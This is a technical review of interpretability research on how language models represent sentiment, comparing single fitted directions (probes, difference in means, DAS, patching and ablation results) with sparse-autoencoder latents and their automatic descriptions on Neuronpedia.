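# Is sentiment one feature or many? Single directions and sparse dictionaries in language models

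## Directions, dictionaries and the meaning of "feature"

Sentiment is the favourable or unfavourable attitude a text expresses towards its subject. People who sort reviews or news by tone usually treat sentiment as a scale from complaint to praise. The designers of a large language model don't give it such a scale, but train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Pleased and disappointed reviewers continue their sentences differently, so the model's internal numbers presumably contain some record of the difference.

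Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use two methods to study how a language model represents sentiment. Some fit a single line through the model's internal states, running from negative to positive. Others break the same states into thousands of narrow components and find several that respond to praise, complaint or particular emotions. The two methods give different counts, but the difference could come from the methods rather than the model.

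### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. In a transformer, the usual design, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network transforms the information gathered at the current token. Both add their results to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

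An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream activations each have 4,096 numbers. Attention carries context forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a review can reflect the whole review.

Reading the 4,096 numbers one at a time is not much use. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors, which also applies to the residual stream. If we transform every vector in some arbitrary way and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, though every coordinate has a different value. Nothing in the architecture ties a meaning to a coordinate. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that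 may draw on all the coordinates.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents properties of its input as directions, and that an activation is a weighted sum of them:

activation = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction for one property, and each x is the strength of that property in the text. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if the model had a direction for gender. The hypothesis is only about how the model stores properties. The model may need a lot of non-linear computation to work out that a review is sarcastic, but it stores the result by adding it to the activation.

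In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset each time, and to separate claims that information is present in an activation from claims that the model uses it. By that standard, "sentiment is linear" should be replaced with a more specific claim, such as "a linear readout recovers the star ratings of film reviews from layer 12 of this model", which could be true even if the same claim about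 tweets or layer 30 is false.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. A feature's representation vector is what gets added to the activation when the feature is present. Its probe vector is what a researcher, or a later layer, multiplies the activation by to read the feature's value. These two vectors can differ. A good probe for positive sentiment has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of all other features, or talk of restaurants will raise its reading merely because people often like restaurants. Even a model with exactly one sentiment feature could therefore have two different vectors that might each reasonably be called "the" sentiment direction.

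A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about many subjects presumably needs to represent more properties than that. The proposed solution, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature also registers on others, which is called interference. For example, if five directions in a plane point at the corners of a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 also registers about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. If few features are active at any moment, such errors stay small and the model can filter them out.

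Garg and colleagues showed that a layer can store m features, with at most k active at once, in a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m if a linear probe must read each feature to within a fixed error. No scheme can do much better. With non-linear decoding, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A model therefore has little need to merge its evaluative distinctions into one sentiment axis to save space, since separate directions for delight, gratitude and complaints about service would take up few extra dimensions.

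### One sentence, two descriptions

As an invented example, suppose a model's activations each have three numbers, and its activation at the last token of "The food was superb but the waiter ignored us" is a = (3, 2, 1).

Fitting a sentiment direction starts with labelled text. A researcher collects positive and negative examples, runs them through the model and averages the activations of each group. Say the positive average is (2.75, 0.5, 1) and the negative average is (1.25, 2.5, 1). The difference in means is (1.5, −2, 0), and dividing by its length, 2.5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, −0.8, 0). The score of any activation is its projection onto v:

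score = a · v = 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 0.2

The average positive example scores 1.25 and the average negative example scores −1.25, so the sentence is close to neutral. A probe, usually a logistic regression trained on the same labels, also yields a single vector and gives each activation one number, though its vector is often somewhat different.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units, its latents, out of a dictionary of many thousands. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

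z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

a ≈ Σ z_i d_i + b

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b_enc holds one offset per latent, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder vector d_i is the direction that latent i contributes, and b is a constant. Suppose the invented model has a dictionary of five latents, more than its three dimensions. Let each latent's encoder row equal its decoder vector, every encoder offset be −0.2, and b be zero.

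| Texts that activate the latent | Decoder vector | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| praise of food | (1, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| complaints about service | (0, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| restaurants | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| grief | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0 |
| boredom | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −1.4 | 0 |

Three latents are active, and they rebuild the activation as (2.8, 1.8, 0.8). The missing (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is the reconstruction error. The dictionary describes the activation as strong praise of one thing and a fairly strong complaint about another, and this is compatible with the direction's near-neutral score because both are correct descriptions of the same three numbers.

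Training sets the encoder and the decoder together. Over a large sample of activations, the procedure minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ S(z)

where â is the reconstruction, S(z) is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Without the penalty a large dictionary could rebuild everything with a blur of small contributions. Early sparse autoencoders took S to be the sum of the latents' values, the L1 penalty. This has a side effect that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out to remove: it charges for strength as well as for number, so the network learns to understate how active its latents are. It also invites a cheat, in which the encoder shrinks every value and the decoder vectors grow to compensate. Developers commonly block that by fixing each decoder vector at length 1.

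Two later variants change the rule for activating latents. TopK keeps the K largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. With K = 2, the restaurant latent in the example would be set to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets those below to zero, and its penalty counts the active latents. If the invented dictionary had thresholds of 0.5 instead of its offsets, the active values would be 3, 2 and 1, and the reconstruction would be exact. Real dictionaries are far larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses public JumpReLU dictionaries with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They contain 425,984 latents in total, with roughly 100 active per token at each layer.

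Human judgement enters before the direction is computed but after the dictionary is trained. Whoever labels reviews as positive decides what v will measure. Training a dictionary produces thousands of unnamed latents, and a researcher or another language model then names each one after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a contrast between known and unknown concepts. A probe needs its concept specified beforehand, whereas a dictionary can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The names in the table are interpretations made this way, and with more text the latent named "complaints about service" might turn out to represent "being ignored".

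### Intervening on an activation

A score that tracks sentiment shows that the activation contains information about sentiment, but not whether the model uses that information. Researchers test this by changing the activation and checking how the output changes.

Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends picking two prompts that differ in one respect, running the model on one and saving its activations, then running it on the other with the saved values written in at a chosen place. Patching only the component along v gives the new activation a − (a · v)v + (a′ · v)v, where a is the original activation and a′ is the saved one.

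Ablation removes part of an activation. Removing the component along v leaves a − (a · v)v, which for the restaurant sentence is (2.88, 2.16, 1), hardly different from before. Ablating the praise latent means setting its value to zero while leaving the other latents and the reconstruction error unchanged, which gives (0.2, 2, 1). Both operations can be described as "removing positive sentiment", but they change the activation in very different ways.

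Steering adds a scaled vector to the model's activations as it generates text, a → a + αv, to push the text towards positive sentiment when α is positive and negative sentiment when α is negative. The vector v can also be a decoder vector from a sparse dictionary.

### Features and latents

The word "feature" causes trouble in this literature because papers use it differently. Peng and colleagues use it for the value of a single unit in a sparse autoencoder. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), a feature is a concept that the model operates on, and a latent is a learned direction that may encode one. The second usage is safer because it leaves open whether a given latent matches anything the model represents. This report therefore uses "feature" for a property of the text that the model represents and "latent" for one unit of a sparse autoencoder.

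Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, so "sentiment", "praise of food" and "praise of food minus complaints about service" all qualify and counting features is meaningless. Under the second, a feature is a property that people can understand, which includes both sentiment and its parts. Under the third, which they preferred but admitted was slightly circular, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The intuition behind all three was that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat minus car" is a mixture. For sentiment, the question is then whether "praise minus complaint" is a feature like "cat" or a mixture like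 "cat minus car".

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, adds the condition that the structure in activation space must causally affect how the model expresses the concept, as well as predict the concept. According to the review, a structure that meets both conditions may still be only one of several representations of the same concept.

Sentiment could be a single feature. The model would then represent one signed quantity, and each of the dictionary's evaluative latents would track it in particular contexts. Sentiment could instead occupy a space of two or three dimensions, with an emotion's pleasantness along one axis and its intensity along another, so any single direction would miss part of it. Or the model might represent approval of food, gratitude, boredom and grief as separate features, and the fitted direction would be an average over whichever of them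 occurred in the labelled examples.

The number of vectors a method returns doesn't show whether sentiment is one feature or many. A difference in means is one vector whatever the model contains. A dictionary has as many latents as its designer chose, and larger dictionaries tend to replace a broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Either way, the difference in means would probably separate good reviews from bad, and a large dictionary would probably contain several latents that respond to praise.

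## The single sentiment direction and the evidence for it

The idea that a language model might represent sentiment in one place slightly predates the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running state, to predict the next byte of about 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels. They then fitted a logistic regression to the network's 4,096 state values and noticed that one value contributed most to its predictions. A threshold on that value alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 values together.

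Radford and colleagues also fixed the value while the network generated text. At 1, the network produced satisfied reviews, and at −1 it produced complaints with an occasional cheerful sentence. They concluded that this one number, the "sentiment neuron", held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that conclusion by deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87%. With the neuron as the only input, accuracy was 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. So one number was enough to classify most reviews, but the network held enough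 other information about sentiment for a classifier to do without that neuron. The experiment doesn't show whether the network itself relied on the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the classifier's inputs.

Radford and colleagues suspected that their network's gates, which act on each state value separately, had encouraged it to represent sentiment in a single value. A transformer's architecture doesn't favor individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so the counterpart of a sentiment neuron there is a direction.

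### Five ways to fit a direction

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of the sentiment direction in transformers. It used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. A workshop version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), adds Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral models for some experiments and a test on longer reviews.

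The training prompts all followed one very simple template, as in "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", with a few dozen possible adjectives. Tigges and colleagues recorded the activation at the adjective and used five methods to fit a direction.

| Method | Direction it returns | Needs labels | Needs the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | average positive activation minus average negative activation | yes | no |
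| Logistic regression | weights of a probe that separates positive from negative | yes | no |
| 2-means | line between the centres of the two clusters that best fit the activations | no | no |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | line along which the activations vary most | no | no |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | direction along which patching changes the model's answer most | yes | yes |

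DAS takes a positive and a negative prompt, swaps the components of their activations along a candidate unit vector θ, and has the model continue both prompts. The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw next-token scores, or logits, for words like "great" and for words like "terrible". DAS adjusts θ by gradient descent so that the swap moves the logit difference as far as possible towards the other prompt's sentiment. Unlike the first four methods, which only describe how the activations are arranged, DAS chooses a direction by its effect on the model's output. It can also fit a plane or a larger subspace by learning several perpendicular directions and swapping the components along all of them at once.

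The success of the two methods without labels is less surprising given the dataset, which repeats one sentence with different strongly positive or negative adjectives. Sentiment is the main thing that varies, so the choice of dataset provides the information that labels would otherwise provide.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between pairs of the five directions ranged from 72.6% (2-means and DAS) to 99.1% (difference in means and logistic regression), where 100% means parallel and zero means perpendicular. A random direction had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues took the five to be noisy approximations of one direction. That is reasonable for GPT-2 small, although a similarity of 72.6% still corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees.

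The claim of a single direction is harder to defend for some of the models in the 2024 version. In Gemma-2B, the directions found by 2-means and logistic regression had a cosine similarity of only 45.8%. In StableLM-3B, the similarity between 2-means and DAS was 29.5%, an angle of 73 degrees. These figures are still far above chance, but the methods found largely different directions even though they all used the same adjectives in the same template.

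### What the direction tracks

Tigges and colleagues used OpenWebText, a large sample of web pages, to find out what the direction responds to in ordinary text. They scored tokens by projecting their activations in GPT-2 small's first layer onto the direction. They then divided the range of scores into 20 equal intervals, sampled 20 tokens from each and asked GPT-4 to label them positive, neutral or negative. Negative words filled the low end of the range, positive words the high end, and neutral words a wide middle.

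They also classified the top 0.1% of scores as positive and the bottom 0.1% as negative, and compared these classifications with GPT-4's labels. Agreement ranged from 78% for 2-means to 89% for logistic regression. The 2024 version gives different figures for the same model, from 80.8% for DAS to 90.5% for logistic regression. It also reports the same five figures for Pythia-2.8B, so one of the two sets is probably labelled with the wrong model. The result covers only extreme scores in the first layer, where an activation reflects little more than the word itself.

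The direction transferred unevenly to other kinds of words. Tigges and colleagues used 2-means to fit a direction on adjectives in GPT-2 small, then tested it on verbs and on sentences with adverbs describing a traveller walking cheerfully or miserably. In layers 1 to 9, it classified every verb correctly but only 55% to 84% of the adverb sentences, depending on the layer. A single, general sentiment feature should have done better on the adverbs, though a model this small may not infer the traveller's feelings.

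Negation is a better test of whether the direction captures more than the sentiment of individual words. In "You never fail", the word "fail" should start out negative and become positive once the model incorporates "never". Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 such examples and compared the negated word's score after the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The sign flipped in 78% of the examples with the PCA direction, 89% with difference in means, 96% with 2-means and DAS, and 100% with logistic regression. The later layers evidently revise the score based on context and write the new value along the same direction.

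Tigges and colleagues also looked at which neurons in GPT-2 small write along the direction. Most contribute almost nothing, but a few contribute a lot, and the ones they inspected respond to very specific patterns. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, another to negative words after contractions like "didn't", and a third to "but" after "not bad". These examples are anecdotal, as they admit, but they show how a single direction and many specialised neurons could both be accurate descriptions of the same model, with each neuron adding to the same direction.

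### Swapping the direction

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction with patching tests on SST, using directions fitted only on the film template. They dropped the 17% of phrases that Pythia-1.4B misclassified and made 460 pairs of equal length and opposite sentiment from the rest. In each pair, they replaced one phrase's component along the direction with the other's at a single layer, and checked whether the model's answer switched between "Positive" and "Negative". In the table, a 100% shift means that the logit difference changed sign and kept its size.

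| Direction | Template prompts flipped | SST phrases flipped | Shift in SST logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| 2-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
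| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Each figure is the best result across all layers, so the figures slightly overstate how well every method works. But a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives changed the model's classification of more than half of a set of unrelated phrases, while a random direction had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that sentiment in Pythia-1.4B has a component that different tasks share.

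The size of that component depends heavily on the method. Difference in means, the most common way to fit a sentiment direction, flipped 17.4% of the phrases, a third as many as DAS. (This comparison appears only in the 2023 version, because the 2024 version omits difference in means and PCA from the table.) The charitable explanation is that DAS finds the direction that later layers use, whereas difference in means also picks up every other difference between positive and negative adjectives.

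A less charitable explanation is that DAS found a shortcut. Suppose positive and negative prompts differ by an amount δ along a direction u, which later layers ignore, while another direction w strongly affects the output but has the same value in both prompts. Patching along (u + w)/√2 then changes the activation by δ/2 along u and by δ/2 along w. The change along w flips the answer, although the model never uses w to represent sentiment. Tigges and colleagues knew that DAS can overfit and can push activations outside their normal range, and they included simpler methods such as logistic regression as a check. The success on SST makes a shortcut somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. The expected answers are words like "great" in the template and "Positive" in the SST prompts, so w would have to push the model towards favourable answers in general.

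The rows for two and three dimensions bear most directly on whether sentiment is one feature. DAS did worse when it could patch a whole plane, though we might expect it to do better if the model used a plane to represent sentiment. The 2024 version adds a similar sweep in GPT-2 small, where extra dimensions improved the fit to the template's adjectives but not the results on short stories about people's moods. Tigges and colleagues offer this as support for a shared, one-dimensional sentiment feature.

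Overfitting explains the same results at least as well. An extra dimension should never hurt performance during training, since DAS can fit one that has no effect. If the larger subspace then does worse on new text, DAS must have used the extra dimension to fit quirks of the film template. The template also lacks a second dimension of sentiment. It contrasts "incredible" with "horrible", but has nothing like the difference between a bored reviewer and an outraged one. The experiment therefore shows that only one dimension transfers from this template, not that sentiment in SST has only one dimension. A fairer test would fit one, two and three dimensions on varied reviews and compare them on held-out reviews.

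The 4.5-point gap between one and two dimensions is also small and could easily be due to chance, since with 460 pairs the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The 14-point drop at three dimensions is too large to be explained by chance.

### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues also removed the DAS direction from Pythia-2.8B's activations by replacing the component along it with its average value at every token and layer. They tested the model on SST reviews that contained at least one comma and that it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The 2024 version repeats the test on 2,000 IMDB reviews, most of them several sentences long, and accuracy fell to 57%.

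A comma was required because the model had been found to store sentiment there. When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the total effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered sentiment from the preceding words and stored it there for later use. They call this the summarization motif.

They then replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, and accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than before. So almost everything this task needs from the commas seems to lie along a single direction. This is probably the study's best evidence for the one-feature view, because it compares that direction with the full activation at the same positions and on the same task.

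Punctuation also matters in stories. One set of prompts introduces a person who loves parties and another who hates them, invites both to a gala and asks how one of them feels. Tigges and colleagues patched the information that attention heads carry forward from chosen tokens, without changing how much attention each token received. Patching the phrases before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%. The full stops became more important when irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles were inserted after each preference. With nothing inserted, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, and with 22 extra tokens it had 1.15 times the effect. In Mistral-7B, which the 2024 version of the paper adds, patching the punctuation reduced the logit difference by 100% and patching the phrases reduced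 it by only 16%. Because these tests swap everything stored at the punctuation, they show where the model stores sentiment but not how many dimensions it uses.

An experiment on GPT-2 small supports the single direction less strongly. Tigges and colleagues traced the model's processing of the film template to nine attention heads. Some of these read the adjective and the verb and write a summary at the second "movie", and others read the summary and the original words when the model produces its answer. Patching this circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 58.3% of the answers when limited to the sentiment direction and 97% when it included all directions. The gap is smaller when measured by logit difference, which dropped by 54.8% and 75% respectively.

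Tigges and colleagues reasonably conclude that the direction is responsible for most of what the circuit does. But nearly 40% of the answers flipped only when the rest of the activation changed as well, even though the test used the same template that supplied the direction. The rest of the activation may include sentiment that the direction misses. It also includes which adjective and verb the prompt contained, and the model may use that information to choose its next word without any further notion of sentiment. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

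### Newer models

Researchers have since found similar directions in newer and larger models. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, examined 14 models with 560 million to 32 billion parameters. Their direction was the first principal component of the average activations for nine emotion categories, so finding it required no positive or negative labels. In Qwen3-4B, a positive SST sentence scored higher along this direction than a negative one 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples. The direction was clearest in the six Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B. It was too weak to detect in three older small models, including a Pythia model. That result fits poorly with the findings of Tigges and colleagues, who based their case partly on Pythia, but the two groups fitted their directions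 differently.

Radwan and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to Donnelly and Roegiest's on the sentiment neuron. They removed the direction from Qwen3-4B's activations and trained a new probe on what remained. On the same ranking measure, the new probe scored 90.7%, compared with 90.9% for a probe trained on the full activations. Removing random directions lowered the score by much less, but almost all the information about sentiment was still available in the rest of the activations.

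Two months later, Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed much the same direction and got a result that looked very different. He removed it at every layer and token while the model ran, and measured sentiment with a probe he had trained on unaltered activations. The probe's accuracy fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points.

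The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Training a new probe shows whether sentiment information exists elsewhere, since the probe can use any trace that remains. The old probe still reads the direction it learned, so it shows only how much it depended on that direction. Unlike the SST ablation by Tigges and colleagues, neither test uses the model's own answer.

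The largest drop is also harder to interpret because Radwan sets the component to zero instead of to its average. If the average is far from zero, this shifts every activation the same way, and the old probe may then put nearly all sentences on one side of its threshold. Qwen3-8B's accuracy after the ablation was 50.46%, about what a classifier would get by giving every sentence the same label. Setting the component to its average, as was done in 2023, avoids this problem.

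The newer models also differ in how they respond to steering. Tigges and colleagues had made GPT-2 small's continuation of a glowing film review gradually negative by adding increasingly large negative multiples of the direction. Radwan found that adding his direction shifted the sentiment of text generated by Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 between the amount added and the sentiment of the result. In Qwen and Gemma models the correlation was below 0.05. Adding the direction therefore had no measurable effect on what the Qwen models wrote, even though removing it did the most damage to the probe in that family. Whether the direction is "causal" depends on the model and the test.

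### One direction or an average of several

Tigges and colleagues were unsure themselves what they had found. They ask whether the direction serves for sentiment of every kind, or whether each task has its own direction and they had only found the first principal component of these. They also suspect that it could split into more specific features. (A further question they raise is whether one two-sided axis differs from a pair of separate positive and negative directions.)

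The worry about principal components is serious because an average of several features would pass most of the tests above. Suppose a model has separate directions for approval of films, food and parties, and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their first principal component is the direction of their average, and its cosine similarity with each of the three is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A score along it would separate good from bad in all three subjects. A direction fitted on films would partly transfer to food. Removing the average would take away two thirds of each direction's squared length, so accuracy would drop in every subject, but a new probe could still recover sentiment from the remaining third. The experiments showed roughly this pattern.

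If sentiment is one feature rather than many, removing the shared direction should leave nothing that differs systematically between praise and complaint. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined what remains in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event appears with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, from specialists to children. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one. Their sentiment direction is the average of these differences over the training events, which makes it a difference in means with the event and style held constant.

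On events kept out of the fitting, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with this direction, but the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference for individual pairs. The average matches better because averaging cancels much of what varies between pairs. If the direction accounted for a fifth of each difference's squared length and the rest were unrelated between pairs, the average over the 132 held-out pairs for tone would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the direction. A near-perfect match between averages is therefore weak evidence of how well the direction describes any one text.

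After removing the sentiment direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a pair's tone or audience from what remained, with accuracy 5 to 36 percentage points above a strict threshold set using shuffled labels. The step from complaint to praise is thus somewhat different in formal and casual writing, and a direction fitted on one will be slightly wrong for the other.

This supports the suspicion that the sentiment direction is partly an average, but it doesn't show that there are several sentiment features. Good and bad outcomes differ in content as well as in sentiment. For example, a restaurant that warns its customers properly has done something different from one that leaves them waiting. Much of the remainder may reflect what happened, described in words that suit the tone.

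Du and colleagues tested whether directions outside the sentiment direction affect what a model writes. They added a tone vector to Llama's activations after removing its component along the sentiment direction. A GPT-4o judge preferred the steered text for its match to the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the requested sentiment. But the tone vector is an average over both positive and negative texts, so this result shows that tone and sentiment can vary independently in Llama, which is, if anything, evidence for a separate sentiment direction. Confirming the doubt that Tigges and colleagues raised would require showing that a model uses information outside the sentiment direction to determine whether a text is favourable.

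## What sparse dictionaries find in emotional and evaluative text

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal sentiment that a fitted direction misses. But no one appears to have published a systematic catalogue of the latents that respond to plain praise and complaint. The closest evidence comes from public web pages about individual latents and from studies of named emotions such as fear and joy. Both contain many evaluative and emotional latents, but conclusions about the number of sentiment features depend heavily on how people chose and named those latents.

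### Reading a latent

Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each of about 50 million latents and other vectors. A latent's page typically shows a language model's description of it, the texts that activate it most strongly, the share of tokens on which it is active, and the tokens it promotes. The promoted tokens are those that score highest when the latent's decoder vector is multiplied by the model's output matrix, skipping any layers in between.

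One example is latent 5893 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on 0.107% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia. The token it promotes most is "unprofessional", and its top ten also includes "terrible", "horrible", "awful" and "appalling". GPT-4o-mini described the latent as "references to dining experiences and restaurant reviews", while two Gemini models described it as negative sentiment and negative evaluations. The Gemini models apparently worked from the promoted tokens as well as the activating text, which would explain the difference. All three descriptions could be right if the latent is active in restaurant reviews and makes complaints more likely. People tend to call staff unprofessional, not food or films, so "complaints about service" may be a better name than "negative sentiment".

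A latent's strongest examples can also correct a first impression of what it represents. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of 12,288 latents for sentence embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole sentence. Three sentences illustrate one of these latents. In the first, a track gets positive reviews from music critics, and in the second, critics commend Beyoncé's singing. In the third, the reviews are mixed, and critics both praise and criticise the use of a sample. Someone who read only the first two would probably name the latent "praise for music", but the third suggests that it responds to any report of how critics received a song, whether or not they liked it.

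### Misleading descriptions

Some automatic descriptions are much less accurate. GPT-4o-mini described a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B as "positive and negative sentiment expressions or classifications", but Neuronpedia lists its promoted tokens as "pos", "Pos", "POS", "getPos", "setPos" and similar strings. "getPos" and "setPos" look like names of code functions that get or set a position. The latent probably tracks the string "pos". Sentiment datasets often use "pos" to label positive examples, which may explain GPT-4o-mini's mistake.

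Neuronpedia describes another latent, in layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, as "negative comments or expressions of disappointment", yet the ten tokens it promotes most all contain a double dash. The description could still be right if the latent is active on complaints and predicts a dash because annoyed people use a lot of them. The latent could equally be one for dashes whose strongest examples happened to include some complaints.

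How often a latent is active helps check whether its description is accurate. One latent in layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B has the description "sentiment analysis", but Neuronpedia reports that it is active on 4.1% of tokens, nearly 40 times as often as the complaint latent above. It promotes conjunctions and word endings in several languages. This activity is far too broad for a latent about sentiment analysis. A fourth latent, in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, promotes the word "sentiment", according to Neuronpedia. It seems to concern sentiment as a topic, which a text can discuss without being positive or negative. A count of latents with "sentiment" in their descriptions could include all of these.

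The tokens a latent promotes can also be misleading. Neuronpedia describes a latent in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as positive sentiments and recommendations about experiences or services, but the latent promotes "ApiModel", "Javadoc" and other code fragments. About fourteen more layers process the latent's contribution before the output, so its direct effect on the output may be meaningless even if the description is accurate. For latents in the middle of a model, the texts that activate them are better evidence than the tokens they promote.

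### What activates the latents

Many latents seem to respond to evaluative language, but often only to one use of it. Neuronpedia describes a latent in layer 7 of GPT-2 small as "negative words or phrases expressing disapproval or disappointment". It promotes "deterrent", "distraction", "magnet" and "asset", nouns that could complete a judgement but aren't all unfavourable. The Neuronpedia description of another latent, in layer 10 of the first Gemma-2B, mentions strong sentiment but doesn't specify whether it is positive or negative.

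Praise can also activate different latents depending on its purpose. Willison, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes Anthropic's examples from Claude 3 Sonnet, which include latents for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and empathy. The first comes from a dictionary of about a million latents and the other two from one of about 34 million, so together they don't show how a single dictionary represents praise. Sarcastic and sincere praise use much the same words, so a latent that separates them must depend on context.

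In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the names of 26 emotions to find related latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took related words from a large survey in which people gave the first words that came to mind for a cue such as "joy". For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose latents most resembled those of the emotion's name. They then counted every latent active on any of these words as part of that emotion.

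A text can imply an emotion without naming it. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used 9,870 texts labelled with the emotion their writers reported, such as accounts of getting into university or eating a spoiled nut. Each prompt contained a text and ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the model had to choose from anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Shu and colleagues then looked for latents that were active at the final token and affected the answer.

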